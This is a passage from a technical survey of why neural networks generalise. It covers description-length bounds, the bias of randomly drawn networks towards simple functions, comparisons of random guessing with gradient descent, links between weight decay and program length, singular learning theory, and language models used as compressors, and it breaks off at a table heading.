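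A good guess can also come from earlier learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers language models that receive further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model existed before this training, so the code only has to describe the change to its weights. This resembles Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal to leave everything the learner already has out of the description length.

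*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the approach to prompts, the instructions given to a model, and uses more informative priors to tighten the bounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, a 20-token prompt takes 312 bits, and 1,000 examples leave a margin of 33 percentage points. A prior that gives sensible prompts higher probability, so that they take only 5 bits per token, would reduce the margin to 19 points. Such a prior helps only if it assigns high probability to the prompt that works.

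Experiments have found rules with short descriptions that fit real data sets, but the theorem does not guarantee that such rules exist. Researchers dispute whether bounds of this kind explain generalisation. The bounds also start from a network that training has already found. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from the training curve gives evidence that a model contains little information, but does not explain why.

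## Whether randomly chosen networks compute simple functions

One proposed explanation of why training finds networks with short descriptions is that simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights. If so, most networks that fit the data will be simple, whatever method finds them.

### The prior over functions

Suppose we draw all of a network's weights θ at random, usually from the same bell curve that supplies the starting weights for training. The network then computes some function, and the prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that this function is f:

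$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) measures how much of the weight space computes f.

Even a tiny network has an uneven prior. Take one with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If both weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the prior is as follows:

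| Function | Weights that compute it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | Both positive | 1/4 |
| x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

The other ten functions of two bits never occur.

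In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis claimed that networks favour functions with short descriptions in a code nobody designed with networks in mind, such as a Lempel–Ziv compressor. Showing only that some functions are more likely than others would prove little, because every prior is a preference for short descriptions in some code.

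### A bound borrowed from the coding theorem

The theoretical motivation is Levin's coding theorem. Feed a universal machine with coin flips, and let P_U(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops. Then

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P_U(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c}$$

where c does not depend on x. The left side holds because the shortest program for x already contributes 2^−K(x). The right side means that a string cannot become probable merely by having many long programs. If it is probable, it also has a short one.

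A network is not a universal machine, but it too turns random input (the weights) into an output (a function). Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, explain which half of the theorem carries over. Suppose a short program can compute the map from inputs to outputs. The program can then go through all the inputs, count how often each output occurs, and give each output x a code word of about −log₂ P(x) bits. An output with a probability of one in a thousand therefore needs only about 10 bits on top of the program for the map. Turning this around gives the simplicity-bias bound:

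$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here K̃ is a computable substitute for K, usually based on compression. The constants a and b depend on the map, and researchers often fit them to the data.

In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) expect the bound to work when there are many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a simple map between them. The map should also not produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a compressor would wrongly rate as complex.

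The analogy with the coding theorem is loose because there is no lower bound on probability, so a simple function need not be probable. In the two-input network, "x₁ and x₂" is about as simple as "x₁ or x₂" but has probability zero. The 2020 paper gives a less artificial example from biology, the folding of short RNA molecules. Two shapes have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as probable because the other needs isolated bonds that seldom form. Many outputs can be improbable for their complexity, but those at least Δ bits below the upper bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), because only unusually regular inputs produce them.

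The proof also allows a constant factor of unknown size, and it concerns K rather than the output of a compressor. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the bound is useful for a real network.

### Ten-layer networks on seven-bit inputs

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiments. They used a problem small enough to measure completely, in which each input is a string of seven bits. There are 128 such inputs, so a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The networks had ten layers with 40 neurons in each hidden layer, enough to compute any of these functions. The researchers drew random weights 10^8 times and recorded which function each network computed and that function's Lempel–Ziv complexity.

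Earlier studies had found that randomly chosen networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. But they could not change the strength of this bias much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the prior hardly depends on how widely the random weights vary. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. As the standard deviation σ of the weights grows, a tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning that two inputs that differ in a single bit move further apart with every layer until their outputs are almost unrelated. At σ = 1 the prior is much like that of a ReLU network, and at σ = 8 it favours simple functions less strongly.

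The researchers then used a variant of stochastic gradient descent to train networks from 1,000 random starting points. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs.

On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The networks with σ = 1 typically arrived at a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 arrived at a more complex one.

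### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

The σ = 8 networks are still heavily biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias is not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, as 2^−αK with α below 1, a random network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

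Suppose there are 2^K functions of each complexity K from 1 to 128, and compare α = 1 with α = 0.8. The last row is for a target of 50 bits and 64 training examples. It counts only the target and unrelated functions, each of which matches all 64 labels with probability 2^−64.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One 28-bit function against one 128-bit function | 10^30 to 1 | 10^24 to 1 |
| All 28-bit functions against all 128-bit functions | 1 to 1 | 1 to a million |
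| The target against all unrelated functions, after training | 128 to 1 | 1 to 23 |

With α = 0.8, a network that fits the examples will most likely compute something unrelated to the target, even though the prior still looks like an extreme version of Occam's razor if one compares individual functions. In the experiments, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly the same across levels for σ = 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions for σ = 8.

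Another experiment tested this explanation by discarding every function above a chosen complexity limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and when it was lower they usually could not fit the training data. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, a learner that chose at random did steadily worse, roughly in proportion to the limit, as the bound for small classes suggests. The performance of the networks with σ = 1 hardly changed, because they rarely computed the many complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

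### Predicting trained networks from random ones

Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict how complex a trained network's function would be. For a training set S with m examples, their approximation is

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big(1-\varepsilon(K)\big)^m$$

P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K. The error ε(K) comes from the functions of that complexity closest to the target. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing 64 random tests. P(K) depends only on the network and ε(K) only on the target, and neither involves gradient descent.

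The predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ and across several targets and training set sizes. Changing σ changes both the prior and where gradient descent starts, so either could have caused the difference in errors in the training experiment. Because the calculation leaves out gradient descent and still roughly predicts the results, the prior is probably the main cause.

The published version adds experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Here too, networks generalised worse as σ or the number of layers increased. The researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a close neighbour to which the network gives a different label. Random networks with a larger σ were more complex by this measure. The advantage of the more biased networks shrank when the researchers corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the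 MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex. These systems are too large for the Bayesian calculation, so the case for images rests partly on their resemblance to the smaller systems.

The Boolean results are narrower than the title suggests. The inputs are only seven bits long, and a function's Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on how its 128 outputs are ordered. The compressor also overestimates the complexity of such short strings, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. The comparison relies on tanh, and the researchers could weaken the bias towards simplicity but not strengthen it much. They therefore showed that too little bias is harmful but did not test how much would be too much.

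### Narrow teachers

The experiments do not explain why weights drawn without any preference favour simple functions. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, attribute this to redundancy, the same kind of padding that gives short programs more weight on a universal machine. The preference would disappear if each valid description were drawn without padding and with equal probability.

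In a wide network, unused neurons act as the padding. Consider a "student" network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, in which each weight takes one of four values, including zero. Suppose a narrow "teacher" network with five hidden neurons produces the correct labels. The student computes the same function if five of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights. The other 99,500 incoming weights can take any value, so a random student matches the teacher with probability at least 4^−1500.

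That is a minute probability, but only its logarithm matters. Imagine a procedure called guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits all the training data. If a guess matches the teacher with probability p, the procedure stops after roughly 1/p guesses at most. None of the guesses depends on the data, so the procedure in effect chooses from about 1/p rules fixed in advance, and the bound for small classes applies. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the result has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is more than

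$$\frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 21,000 examples. The same kind of bound applied to all 101,000 of the student's weights would require 1.4 million examples. The theorem also implies that, among networks that fit the data, the share that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

In deeper networks the saving is smaller, because the extra neurons also feed into the neurons that copy the teacher, and those connections must be zero too. The saving is large again if each neuron has its own scaling factor, as in many practical designs, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole neuron. The number of examples needed is then close to the number needed for the teacher alone, plus a term that grows only linearly with the student's width.

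The argument depends on the existence of a narrow teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small this teacher would have to be for the theorem to match the actual error of two ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet18, which has an error of about 30 per cent, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet50, it could have a twentieth as many channels per layer and about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but nobody knows whether one of them labels photographs correctly, and ordinary training might not find it even if it exists. A narrow teacher also need not be simple by Lempel–Ziv or any other general measure.

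The theorem assumes correct labels. For noisy labels, Harel and colleagues show in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) that random networks which fit the noise exhibit "tempered" overfitting, meaning that the noise does lasting harm to their predictions but doesn't make them useless.

### Guessing compared with gradient descent

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent rather than by guessing, so it matters whether both methods find the same functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network a million times to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions fit the training data. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which gives the same distribution as random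 networks in the limit of infinite width.

The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random ones. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the random ones. The researchers found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. They concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

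The agreement is impressive, but less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can largely predict a function's probability from the error rates on single images. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The comparison also used a stricter test than guess and check, which accepts any output on the correct side of zero. The random samples had to produce outputs close to fixed target values on the training images, and this may favour networks that generalise better.

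In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on real networks with very small training sets and reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. They proposed that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume. Others call this the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between gradient descent and guessing to a poor choice of starting weights. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent accuracy and guessing 82.8. The starting weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as every training image was classified correctly, so training practically stopped there. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not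 improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications. Gradient descent also nearly always improved networks that guessing had found, although they already fitted the training data perfectly.

They also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better after gradient descent but not after guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Extra layers hurt guessing and did not help gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. The compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so these results cover at most 32 training images.

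Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion with more data. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes with methods from molecular physics and found that typical networks that fit the training data often generalised as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of networks in it. They estimated these numbers with a random walk through the possible weights that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This method finds rare networks that random guessing would never find, though the longest runs took 645 hours.

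The table gives their results for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, on images from ten categories. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at every step. The last column gives the error of typical random networks divided by that of trained ones.

| Training images | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
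| 300 digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 items of clothing | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| 300 items of clothing | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| 600 items of clothing | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. Measured in percentage points, it does shrink in most of their comparisons, but such a gap tends to narrow anyway as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. The ratio of the random networks' errors to the optimiser's rose on the digits and fell on clothing, so in relative terms the random networks fell further behind only on the digits. The experiment therefore only partly reconciles the earlier results, and it does not show what happens with the much larger training sets and continuous weights of ordinary networks.

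It does show that both sources of bias are real. A typical random network that fits 600 training digits classifies 75 per cent of new digits correctly without gradient descent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Training with gradient descent removes more than half of the remaining errors.

The optimiser may contribute in several ways. Peleg and Hein found that it leads to larger margins, so an image has to change more before the network labels it differently. Another candidate is the noise from using small batches. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) isolates this effect in a problem with only two weights and two valleys in the training loss. The deeper and broader valley is an accident of the sample and generalises poorly. Stochastic gradient descent still settled in the other valley, where the gradient varies less from one example to the next. However, this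 noise cannot explain the results in the table, since gradient descent on the whole training set has none.

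## How small weights and flat regions relate to program length

A network's preference among functions comes from both its architecture and its training. Weight decay, a common source of this preference, keeps the weights small during training. Several researchers have tried to prove that small weights correspond to short programs. Others study flat regions, where the weights can change without affecting the loss much.

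### Weight decay

With weight decay, each training step also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1. For plain gradient descent, a step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta c)\,\theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

where c sets the strength of the decay. This has the same effect as adding c/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to a prior that draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero. The correspondence breaks down for the form of weight decay that most large networks use.

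*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes an example in which weight decay seems to determine whether a network memorises its training data or learns a rule. A small transformer learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. It trains on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon gets them all right, while its answers on the other pairs are no better than chance. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100 per cent over a few thousand steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By then the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

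Storing the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and a program that does the addition is far shorter. Both fit the training data, so switching from the first to the second barely lowers the training loss. Furman concludes that weight decay must drive the switch in this case, but doubts that anyone knows how far this explanation extends.

### Musat's theorem

Musat proves an exact relation between small weights and short programs for looped transformers. A looped transformer applies the same layers to its own output over and over, and its working memory grows by one position each time, so it can run any program. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. If F_θ is the function that the network with weights θ computes, then

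$$\min_{F_\theta = f}\; \frac{1}{\delta^p}\sum_i |\theta_i|^p \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. When p = 2, weight decay reduces the sum on the left.

Constant precision makes this sum behave like a count, because every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side. Without constant precision, one could replace a connection of weight 1 with two parallel connections of weight 1/2. The network would compute the same function with half the sum of squares, and further splitting would reduce it again.

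To prove that the weights cannot be smaller, Musat turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has s non-zero weights. Neurons with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so we can remove them, which leaves at most about s neurons. A program can then list the non-zero weights, using about log₂ s bits for the position of each one and only a few more for its value. The program also needs a simulator that can run any network from such a list, but the simulator has a fixed length. The total is about s log₂ s bits, and K(f) cannot exceed it, so s must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

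The other half of the proof turns a program into a network by storing it in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. There are 560 ways to place three non-zero weights in a 4 × 4 grid, so the pattern can store 9 bits. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid with 1,000 non-zero weights can store about 11,400 bits, or more than 11 per weight. To read the grid, the network keeps a row counter and a column counter and looks up one entry on each pass. It copies the program into its working memory and then simulates a universal machine that runs it. The counters and the simulation need comparatively few weights.

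The ratio approaches 1 slowly. For a million-bit program, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the pattern alone takes about 375,000 non-zero weights with the grid size in Musat's proof.

A penalty on the weights can therefore do almost the same job as MDL's two-part code. Musat proves that if the penalty's strength suits the task's complexity, the network with the lowest penalised loss gives a total description almost as short as possible. The relative excess goes to zero as tasks become more complex. Musat's penalty is close to the one in everyday use, whereas other researchers have designed training objectives that target description length directly.

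### The best weights and typical weights

Musat's theorem is about the best possible weights, which training may not find. No training method can always find them, because one that did would also give a good estimate of K for every long string. That is impossible by the same argument that shows no program can compute K.

The theorem also does not show that random weights favour short programs. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output, since a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network rarely connect. A prior like Solomonoff's must give some probability to short programs that work, so it does not follow from the theorem. Musat describes these results as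 partial. Networks with ever more non-zero weights might still often compute simple functions, though not with small norms.

One could instead define a prior directly, so that each extra unit of norm halves a function's prior weight. But there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and each would have a prior weight of about 2^(−K/log₂ K), so the total would be infinite. Mingard and colleagues found a strong bias towards simple functions when they sampled small networks, but those networks had a fixed size and no loops.

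### Circuits and logical formulas

A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers cannot run every program, so small weights in such a network must correspond to something other than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) compares residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before, with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Because a circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, Jacot measures how fast the number of gates grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If it grows as ε^(−γ), halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ.

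Jacot's norm is not the one that weight decay reduces. In its simplest form, it multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly that weight affects the output, and adds up the results:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\| \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\|$$

Suppose we delete connections at random and scale up the ones that remain. If we choose the probabilities well, we can keep about R²/ε² connections and change the output by only about ε. The pruned network then translates into a circuit of roughly that size. The full proof needs a more complicated norm. In the other direction, Jacot combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one residual network with a limited norm.

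The match is looser than Musat's. In the worst case, translating a circuit into a network and back squares the number of gates, for example from 1,000 to a million. Minimising the norm therefore only guarantees a circuit whose size is about the square of the smallest possible. The norm also penalises abrupt changes, so a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has an infinite norm even though a few gates can compute it.

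Jacot mainly wants to know whether training could find small circuits. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit is much better than trying them all. But if γ is above 2, so that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates, averages of easy functions are also easy, up to a constant factor. The set of easy functions is then nearly convex, and convexity usually allows a method that improves a solution step by step to reach the best one. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal circuit in this way, but has not yet done so.

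Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, study a much simpler case, two-layer networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each such network corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by OR. Within a clause, AND joins variables or their negations. An example is

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃

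One hidden neuron computes the first clause, with a weight of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Another computes the second clause, with a weight of 1 for x₃. The output neuron has a weight of 1 for each hidden neuron and fires if either is active. Apart from any thresholds, the network has five non-zero weights, one for each variable in a clause and one for each clause, so a shorter formula means a smaller norm. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the prior over functions for these networks exponentially favours short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias and improves generalisation.

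But the shortest formula can be far longer than the shortest program. For example, a short loop can compute whether seven bits contain an odd number of ones, while a formula in disjunctive normal form needs a separate clause, with all seven variables, for each of the 64 inputs that do. The corresponding network has 512 non-zero weights, although the function's full truth table has only 128 entries.

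Small weights therefore favour short descriptions in a language that depends on the architecture:

| Network | What small weights favour | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer with constant precision | Short programs | Ratio to K/log₂ K tends to 1 |
| Residual network, with Jacot's norm | Small circuits, for functions without abrupt jumps | Number of gates may be the square of the minimum |
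| Two layers, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 | Short formulas in disjunctive normal form | Direct translation |

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, considers how much a good set of weights can change and still be good. Some small changes to a neural network's weights leave its predictions the same, whereas classical statistics assumes that any small change to a model's parameters changes its predictions. Statisticians call models that break this assumption singular. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, for instance, leaves the function exactly the same. In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet agrees that this symmetry alone would be a boring technicality. The theory is interesting because different regions of the weight space can have different symmetries,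 which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. As the tolerance ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, called its multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. The flatter the loss is around the best weights, the smaller λ is.

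Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is w², the weights within tolerance are those between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, V(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The table also gives −log₂ V(ε), the number of bits needed to locate the weights within tolerance.

| Tolerance | Share of weights, loss w² | Bits | Share of weights, loss w⁴ | Bits |
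|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 1% | 6.6 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 10^−8 | 0.01% | 13.3 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10^−12 | 0.0001% | 19.9 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. On this reading, the weight with loss w⁴ counts as half a parameter.

Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy F_n, which is minus the logarithm of the evidence Z_n for n independent observations. This is also the total log loss of a Bayesian learner:

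$$F_n = -\ln Z_n = n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

Here nL_n(w₀) is the total loss of the best weights w₀, and the other terms make up the learner's regret. The term λ ln n appears because n observations can distinguish between weights only down to a tolerance of about 1/n, and −ln V(1/n) is about λ ln n. After a million observations, this term is 10 bits for the weight with loss w² and 5 bits for the one with loss w⁴.

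The formula describes a trade-off between fit and flatness when we apply it to separate regions of the weight space. Suppose one region fits better by 0.01 nats per observation but has λ = 50, while another has λ = 20. Relative to the flatter region, the better fit adds 0.01n nats to the first region's log posterior weight, and the higher λ subtracts 30 ln n. Ignoring constants, the flatter region has more posterior weight until about 31,000 observations, and the better-fitting one has more after that. MDL similarly switches from the fair coin to the biased coin as the data grow.

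### What the learning coefficient says about description length

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects λ to Solomonoff's distribution M. For any computable Bayesian model that meets some smoothness conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that turns coin flips into data with approximately the same distribution as the model. Starting with the whole weight space, the program uses coin flips to choose smaller and smaller cells in proportion to their prior probability. It generates each observation using the weights at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability of the t-th observation is at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6, so the program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of Z_n.

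Since M is a mixture that includes this program, dominance and Watanabe's theorem together give

$$-\ln M(X^n) \le n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

where X^n stands for the n observations. The constant includes the length of the program, which contains a description of the model but does not depend on n.

This is only an upper bound, and M may do much better. Suppose the model is a coin with unknown bias and the true bias is exactly 1/2. M's regret against a fair coin never exceeds a fixed number of bits, while λ ln n grows without limit. So λ describes how many bits it takes to locate good weights inside a given model. It is not the length of a program, because the same predictions may have a shorter description.

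Troiani and Murfet took the idea for their program from a two-part code that Einar Urdshals and colleagues published in 2025. If the true source belongs to the model class, the code's length exceeds the ideal length by the same λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, up to a constant. So λ can be read directly as a description length, but again only relative to the model.

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for Bayesian learning on networks that does not need this assumption. Choose any weights w* and any tolerance ε, and let V* be the share of the weight space whose log probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Then the expected total loss on N labels, in bits, satisfies

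$$\text{loss of the learner} \le \text{loss of } w^* + \log_2 \frac{1}{V^*} + N\varepsilon$$

If V* is 2^−1000 and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w* on 100,000 labels. The proof uses the same dominance argument, with a volume of weights in place of a program's weight.

The bound still holds if a classifier learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then classifies animals indoors. But it applies to a learner that keeps updating on the correct labels, and it does not limit when the errors happen. If the outdoor photographs could not distinguish w* from rules that fail indoors, the learner could lose most of the 1,100 bits just after the move.

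### Deep learning as a search for programs

Bushnaq asks whether Bayesian learning on a network is roughly equivalent to Solomonoff induction with limits on time and memory. For that to be true, each learner would have to predict as well as the other to within a fixed number of bits for translation. Bushnaq expects that programs can match networks, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network. The converse probably doesn't hold for all parametrised models, because some, such as a family of polynomials, cannot run programs.

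It might hold for networks that can, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. The difficulty in Bushnaq's attempts to prove this is the weights that a program does not use. On a universal machine, a short program automatically has many copies because it can be padded with bits that have no effect. In a network, unused weights can interfere with the computation unless other weights switch them off, and those other weights must be specified too. In each attempt, the program's length is multiplied by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, a 1,000-bit program would count as 1,500 bits.

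Furman conjectures more broadly that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. The main evidence comes from looking inside trained networks, such as the one that learned addition by adding angles. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and other parts of the network reuse the same simple detectors.

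Such examples prove that networks can learn program-like solutions, but Furman acknowledges that they do not show that networks usually do, or that training consistently favours simple ones. Complete and clear results of this kind are rare. Furman replies that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, just as someone who studied a game console's processor one transistor at a time would miss the game's program. This is a fair answer to the objection that most networks look too messy to contain programs, but it is not evidence that they contain them.

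The conjecture also lacks a definition of what it means for weights to implement a program. Programs are discrete, but weights can change smoothly from implementing one program to implementing another, with no obvious point where the switch happens. Furman hopes singular learning theory will help. For example, a network with a neuron that never fires acts like a smaller network, so flat directions could mark places where the program becomes simpler.

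Even with a good definition, one would have to explain how training finds the programs. The comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* objects that conditioning a prior on the training data is typically a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent. Conditioning takes account of every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent can reach a solution only if a path of small steps leads to it from the starting weights.

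A standard example shows how much harder a rule can be to find for gradient descent than for a Bayesian learner. Each input has 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether ten particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The learner does not know which ten. There are about 2^44 ways to choose ten positions, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so after 64 examples the chance that any wrong choice still fits is about one in a million. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers these rules would then almost certainly identify the correct one. But a rule that uses only nine of the ten positions is right on exactly half of all inputs, the same as guessing, so gradient descent gets almost no indication that it is close.

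Furman suggests that training builds a solution in stages and succeeds when simpler programs lie along the path to more complex ones. This is speculative, but it would explain the failure here, because no partial solution does better than chance. It would also mean that a program's length does not determine whether training can find it.

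## Whether trained sequence models approximate Solomonoff induction

A language model and Solomonoff's predictor both assign probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence, and log loss measures how well each does. Some researchers think that training on enough varied data turns a network into a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor.

### Training loss as a code length

In theory, a predictor with low log loss gives a short code. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, makes this practical by computing the one code word it needs as it reads the text, which avoids an impossibly large table of code words for every possible text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and repeats this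 until the text ends. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens, and any number inside the interval identifies the text.

Writing down such a number takes less than 2 bits more than the total log loss. If the model gives each of a thousand tokens a probability of 1/8, the file has 3,001 bits. The receiver runs the same model, repeats the divisions and recovers the tokens. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, the file's size depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the tokens. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) therefore estimates compression from the loss, without running an encoder.

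Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with models trained mainly on text. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small grey image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
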